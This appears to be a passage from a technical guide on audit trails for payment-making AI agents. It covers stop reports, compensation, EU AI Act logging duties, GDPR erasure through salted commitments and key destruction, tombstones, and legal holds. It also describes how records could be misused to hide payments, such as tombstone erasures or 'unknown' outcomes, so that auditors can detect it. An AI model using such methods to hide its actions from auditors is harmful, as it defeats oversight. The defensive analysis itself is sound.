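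Restate also lets users restart a task from a chosen step. In its example, an insurance claim passes three human reviewers, then fails because of a bug in the currency conversion. Engineers fix the bug and restart the claim from the conversion, keeping the three approvals. This saves the reviewers' time, but if they approved an amount that the fixed code calculates differently, the company needs new approvals.

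Temporal's *Cancellation* explains that the reset command ends a run and starts a new one, copying the history up to a chosen point. A payment made before that point appears in the histories of both runs, and a program that adds up payments across histories would count it twice. Copied entries should keep the original run's identifier.

### Compensation for completed actions

A stop can't undo a payment that has gone through. The company can try to reverse it with another action, called compensation, such as asking for the money back. Temporal and Restate both let a cancelled task run compensation steps, but developers have to write those steps themselves. Temporal recommends planning them together with the original process.

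Compensation is easy to neglect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artefacts about AI agents, such as research papers, and found that only 2 clearly provided for recovery or rollback and 38 partially did. The systems may have controls that the public material omits, so these figures don't measure how common rollback is.

The audit trail should keep the record of the original payment and add the compensation as a new event linked to that record. If the company changed the payment's status from "success" to "cancelled", the trail would no longer show that the money left. The purchase order also needs a new record, since the company may have to move the order from paid back to open.

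Compensation requires permission, and the stop has revoked the agent's. The controller should therefore have a separate, narrow grant, for example to request the return of payments from this run but not to make new ones. A request to return 4,200 euros will fail if the recipient is a fraudster, and even an honest supplier may take a week to pay, so the record should show "return requested" until the money arrives.

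### When the outcome is unknown

If the connection to the bank instead drops after the harness has sent the payment, the processes still end normally, but the payment's outcome has to stay "unknown" until the bank answers. Without that value, the software would have to guess. A wrong "failure" could lead to a double payment. A wrong "success" could be just as harmful, because the supplier might go unpaid while the record appears to show that the payment went through.

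The stop as a whole also needs a value for insufficient evidence. Zhu and Wang's protocol has three possible results for a stop: the authority can cause no further effects, it still can, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. If evidence is missing, the result is always the third, however long the controller waits.

A report on Ben's stop could look like this:

```json
{
  "run_id": "run-1116-am",
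  "command_record": 518,
  "received_at": "2026-11-16T10:42:00.120Z",
  "accepted_at": "2026-11-16T10:42:00.135Z",
  "agent_stopped_at": "2026-11-16T10:42:03.400Z",
  "stop_confirmed_by": "operating-system",
  "effects_settled_at": null,
  "open_effects": [
    {
      "idempotency_key": "7731-1",
      "amount": "4200.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "status": "unknown",
      "last_evidence": "request sent 10:41:58.600Z, no reply",
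      "ask": "bank",
      "responsible": "ana",
      "check_by": "2026-11-17T12:00:00Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

The idempotency key lets Ana ask the bank about this exact payment, and the amount shows how much money is at risk. The record includes the name and deadline because the company could also hide a payment it doesn't want to explain by marking its outcome "unknown". An auditor can list every outcome still unknown after its deadline and look for those payments in the bank's own records.

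Some outcomes may never be known. Zhu and Wang show that nobody can prove a stop has taken effect at an outside service that has no status query, expiry or final receipt and can't refuse old requests. The company should find out which of these four features a service offers before it lets an agent pay through it.

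## Legal duties, retention and erasure

The EU's AI Act doesn't require the invoice company to log what its agent does, because the Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems and paying suppliers isn't on its list of high-risk uses. The list includes filtering job applications, scoring people for credit and deciding who gets healthcare benefits. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* tells developers that their agent is probably high-risk, but that is true only if the agent does the kind of work on the list.

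Other laws apply to the invoice agent anyway. Accounting law requires the company to keep payment records for years, and data protection law limits how long it may keep anything that identifies a person.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act gives separate duties to a system's provider, which puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a recruitment agent for its own use is both its provider and its deployer.

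According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

Only remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, have specific minimum logging requirements, which are in Article 12(3). Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

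Article 12 doesn't list the fields that any other high-risk system must record. It doesn't mention arguments, policy versions or approvals, and it doesn't require that alterations be detectable. Zhao and colleagues point out that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

The Help Net Security article, whose author is building a log-signing tool, overstates two claims. It says a log has no value as evidence if somebody could have altered it unnoticed, but courts regularly accept ordinary business records. It also says that signing each action with an outside key and chaining the signatures will satisfy the aim of Article 12, but a perfectly signed log would still fall short if it left out the events that reveal a risk.

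Two other articles set the six-month minimum. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the deployer's duty, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page gives the provider's. Each must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An AI company that only supplies the underlying model may be neither provider nor deployer of the recruitment system, so its copies of the agent's requests may be gone when an auditor wants to compare them with the harness's log.

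A six-month retention period can be too short. When Anthropic found its fourth security incident in August 2026, the evidence had been in storage since January. Sharif recommends twelve months for high-risk systems, which is a better default.

### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

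Many texts still give the old date of August 2026. The Help Net Security article was correct when it came out in April, before the change became law. Sharif's draft appeared almost four weeks after the EU published the new dates but still gives the old one. It also cites Article 12(2) for a duty to follow recognised standards, but Article 12(2) contains no such duty. Developers should check a format's legal claims against the Act itself.

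The rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. The transition rule doesn't specify whether replacing the agent's model, which many companies will do within months, counts as a significant change.

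### The two logging standards

A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the Act. Two logging standards are forthcoming. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical basis, while the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects that basis to the Act.

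In September 2026, the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* described it as a final draft, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, listed the European draft, prEN 18229-1, as under development. The European draft had gone out for comments and national approval in May. If the response is positive, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

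The standards catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1, the logging standard, but its citation as a harmonised standard will take longer. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* entry shows about three months between the quality management standard's adoption in July 2026 and its start as a harmonised standard in October. If the logging standard takes as long, companies would have about three months to adapt to it before December 2027.

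ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) leaves most choices to the company, which must decide which events to log according to their risk. It recommends but does not require timestamps and keeping entries in the order of events. However, the documentation must justify the accuracy of any timestamps and specify what the system does when log memory is full. Under the draft, logging can include checks for tampering, and the company must identify its own integrity needs.

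VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists mainly error details to log: codes, severity, retries and recovery. These would help more with a failed payment than with one that succeeded but went to a fraudster.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the text of prEN 18229-1, has a stronger retention rule for systems that could cause irreversible harm. The provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Keeping logs for six months would not be enough for a rejected job applicant who learns of discrimination two years later. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so a missing approval could belong in the log. Its definition of "integrity" includes accuracy and completeness, so a vendor's claim of integrity under this standard needs a separate check for each.

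### Two older regimes with firmer rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated electronic records since 1997 under 21 CFR Part 11, which applies to drug makers and other firms it supervises. Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail showing when operators create, modify or delete a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, though firms must still follow the underlying rules for each kind of record.

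Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) long required securities brokers and dealers to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, they may instead use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete trail of every modification and deletion and can re-create the original.

| Rule | What the log or trail must contain | Protection against alteration | Minimum retention |
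|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; four specific items for remote biometric identification | None specified in Article 12 | Six months |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Time of each operator entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record | Changes must leave earlier information visible | As long as the record itself |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Under the audit-trail option, every change and deletion, its time and, where applicable, who made it | Unalterable storage, or a trail that can restore the original | Three or six years for most records |

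Both American rules mainly protect stored documents, whereas an agent's trail also has to show actions in the outside world. The rules rely on inspectors who can demand the records and penalise a firm that can't produce them, and neither rule requires a witness outside the firm.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

Suppose invoice 7728, for 850 euros, came from Lena, a self-employed designer. Her name, bank account and fee are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company may keep them in identifiable form only as long as it needs them for its stated purposes. Lena can also ask the company to erase them.

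A person's right to have her data erased has exceptions. The company can refuse to erase payment details that accounting law requires it to keep, or records it needs for a legal claim. Neither exception justifies keeping an email in which she mentioned an illness once nobody needs it. When accounting law no longer requires the company to keep the payment details, it must erase them too, unless it has another valid reason to keep them.

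The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The Act requires logs from remote biometric systems to identify the people who verified each match, so Sharif's claim that its record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep personal data is wrong for those systems.

Erasing a record from an ordinary hash chain looks like tampering, so an auditor can't tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. A public blockchain is worse, because nobody can remove anything from it. In draft guidelines of April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles.

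### Fingerprints of guessable values

Replacing Lena's details with their fingerprint doesn't solve the problem, because anyone with the supplier list could guess them, as with the fingerprints of arguments in Sharif's format. If the fingerprint covers only the supplier, the account and an amount of up to 10,000 euros, a list of 2,000 suppliers leaves few possibilities to try:

```
2,000 suppliers × 1,000,000 amounts in cents = 2 billion guesses
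```

A single graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 fingerprints per second, so the search would take seconds.

The Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, described this attack in its 2014 opinion on anonymisation. It classed hashing as pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person but doesn't make it anonymous. The Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 paper on hash functions, where they stressed that much depends on the number of possible inputs.

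Whether a fingerprint is personal data can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal data for everyone. The company can use its supplier list to identify Lena, but an outside witness with only a checkpoint probably has no realistic way to do so.

Sharif's format has this problem after an erasure. It recommends keeping any fingerprint the record had of the full original content, to prove that the content existed.

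### What survives the erasure of one invoice record

When the harness writes a record, it should keep the sensitive details (the payload) outside the chain and put only their fingerprint in it, as in the prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues. Deleting the payload then leaves every link intact.

To stop people from guessing the payload, the harness should add a salt, which is a long random value, before computing the fingerprint. Anyone with the payload and the salt can check the resulting salted commitment. After the company destroys both, testing a guess about Lena would also require guessing the salt, which is infeasible if the salt is 32 random bytes.

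For invoice 7728, the permanent part could look like this:

```json
{
  "run_id": "run-1116-am",
  "sequence": 405,
  "written_at": "2026-11-16T09:02:41.530Z",
  "written_by": "harness/5.2",
  "action": "bank.pay",
  "policy": {"id": "payments", "version": 12, "verdict": "allow"},
  "outcome": "success",
  "payload_commitment": "6be1...0d",
  "prev_hash": "27fa...c9"
}
```

The company stores the erasable part elsewhere, in encrypted form:

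```json
{
  "salt": "f3a9...71",
  "payee": "Lena Example",
  "account": "DE00-EXAMPLE-8820",
  "amount": "850.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "invoice": "7728",
  "external_ref": "BANK-88120290"
}
```

The bank's transaction number belongs in the erasable part because the bank could use it to identify Lena. When the accounting period ends, the company destroys the erasable part and leaves the other part unchanged.

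| Question | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harness record a payment at 09:02? | Yes | Yes |
| Which policy allowed it? | Version 12 | Version 12 |
| Has anyone altered record 405? | The chain and outside checkpoints can show this | The same |
| Who received the money, and how much? | Lena, 850 euros | Unknown from the trail |
| Is a copy of the payload genuine? | Anyone can check it against the commitment | Only if the copy includes the salt |

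The last row matters if an auditor received the payload years earlier. That copy would still verify, so the company needs a list of everyone it gave copies to and should ask them to delete theirs too.

The remaining data may not be anonymous. As long as the company has its bank statement, it can look up which payment went out at 09:02, so the statement and the payload need matching deletion dates. France's data protection authority, CNIL, was similarly cautious in its 2018 guidance on blockchains, which said that destroying the data needed to check a commitment comes close to the effect of erasure.

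### Destroying keys

Deleting a payload from the main database may leave copies in backups. If the company encrypts each payload with a separate key, it can make all copies of a payload unreadable at once by destroying that payload's key. This is called crypto-erasure. It works only if the backups don't also contain the key, and only as long as the encryption remains secure.

The Agent Flight Recorder's keys don't suit this purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute each record's key from a batch key, which comes from a master secret. If the company deleted the key for record 405, anyone with the master secret could compute it again. Giving each record its own random key avoids this. For 10,000 records a day, 32-byte keys would take up about 117 megabytes a year.

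The recorder's event record also contains a plain fingerprint of the unencrypted payload. Even if the key were permanently gone, somebody could still test guesses against that fingerprint, so the salt is needed as well as the encryption.

Kodathala's gateway clears the encrypted payload and keeps the row and its place in the chain. It encrypts stored data under one master key, so anyone with that key could still read a cleared payload from an old backup. The company would have to delete such backups too, or wait for them to expire.

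### Tombstones

Erasing personal data that is already in the chain requires a different method. Sharif's draft replaces the record with a tombstone, which keeps the original identifier, time and link but not the content. The next record's link doesn't match the tombstone, so the tombstone also stores the original record's hash, and the checking program accepts the break.

A dishonest company could easily hide a transfer to a fraudster by replacing its record with a tombstone and entering "gdpr_art17" as the reason. The trail would still pass the check. The tombstone keeps the original signature, but that signature covers the destroyed content and doesn't show who approved the deletion.

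The draft also sets every tombstone's outcome to "success", whatever the original outcome was. Replacing the record of a blocked payment with a tombstone would therefore remove the evidence that the check had stopped it.

Every erasure should produce a new signed event record that identifies the erased record, the legal ground and the two people who approved the deletion. If the run has already closed, this record can go in a follow-up trail. An auditor could then compare the erasures with the requests the company received, and look closely at any erasure made soon after a complaint.

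### Showing an auditor one record

The same separation lets the company disclose a single payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues' procedure works as follows:

1. The company gives the auditor the event record, the encrypted payload, that record's key and a Merkle proof.
2. The auditor decrypts the payload and checks that its fingerprint matches the one in the event record.
3. The auditor uses the proof to check that the event record belongs to a batch whose root an outside party holds.

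If a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can open every record in it. If each record had an independent key, the company could hand over only the keys for the records named in the order. The company could also make a separate commitment for each field, so it can show the amount without the account number.

Selective disclosure lets the company choose which records the auditor sees. The company might show three proper payments and withhold an improper one, so the auditor should choose the records from the full list of event records.

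### Who may read the trail

Inside the company, an engineer looking for a fault rarely needs Lena's bank details, and an accountant doesn't need the agent's prompts, so a separate key for each kind of payload can restrict access to the people who need it. The system should also write a separate event record whenever somebody opens a payload, because browsing suppliers' details leaves no other trace.

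According to VDE's summary, the international standard requires outsiders to have permission and to be able to store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

Under the amended AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documentation from the market surveillance authority, which can demand it from the provider or deployer. These bodies are entitled to a machine-readable format, so a recruitment company that can produce only screenshots may be unable to meet the request.

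Lena can ask for a copy of the data about her. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank's access logs, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer could find out when and why staff had looked at his data, but normally not which employees had done so. The company therefore needs to be able to remove Ana's name from a record before it gives Lena a copy.

### Staff surveillance

The trail is also a detailed record of Ana's working day. It shows when she approved each payment, how long she took, which stops she ordered and what reasons she gave. A manager could use it to rank supervisors by speed, and Ana might then hesitate to pause the agent if she thought it could count against her.

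Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The invoice agent doesn't fall under that rule, but the GDPR and national employment law still apply. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

A pseudonym such as "supervisor-17" helps if the company keeps the list of names separately. Sharif also allows a role instead, but this doesn't identify the person who acted.

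Approval times have a legitimate use in checking whether people read what they approve. If 200 approvals took one second each, nobody was reading them, and the company needs to know that when the approvals are meant to prevent fraud. It can check approval times for the whole department and look at individuals only when investigating a specific incident. It should agree on that rule with its staff before turning on the logging.

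### Legal holds

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything that may be relevant to a dispute. If Lena threatens to sue because her 850 euros never arrived, the company has to preserve the record even if it is due for deletion next week. US federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it.

The hold has to cover the key and the salt as well as the event record, because without the key the payload is unreadable, and without the salt nobody can check it against the chain. The old policy text, the prompts and the email that supplied the account number may also matter. The company should also ask the bank and the payment provider to keep their records, since their own deletion schedules will otherwise continue.

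A hold and a scheduled erasure may reach the storage system at almost the same moment. The hold should take precedence whichever arrives first, because the company can lift a hold later but can't restore a destroyed key. The system therefore has to process the two commands one at a time and check for holds immediately before it destroys anything.

Holds can also become an excuse for keeping everything. Each hold should name the dispute, the records covered, the person responsible and a review date. When Lena's claim is settled, the person responsible lifts the hold, and the system erases the payloads whose deletion dates have passed.
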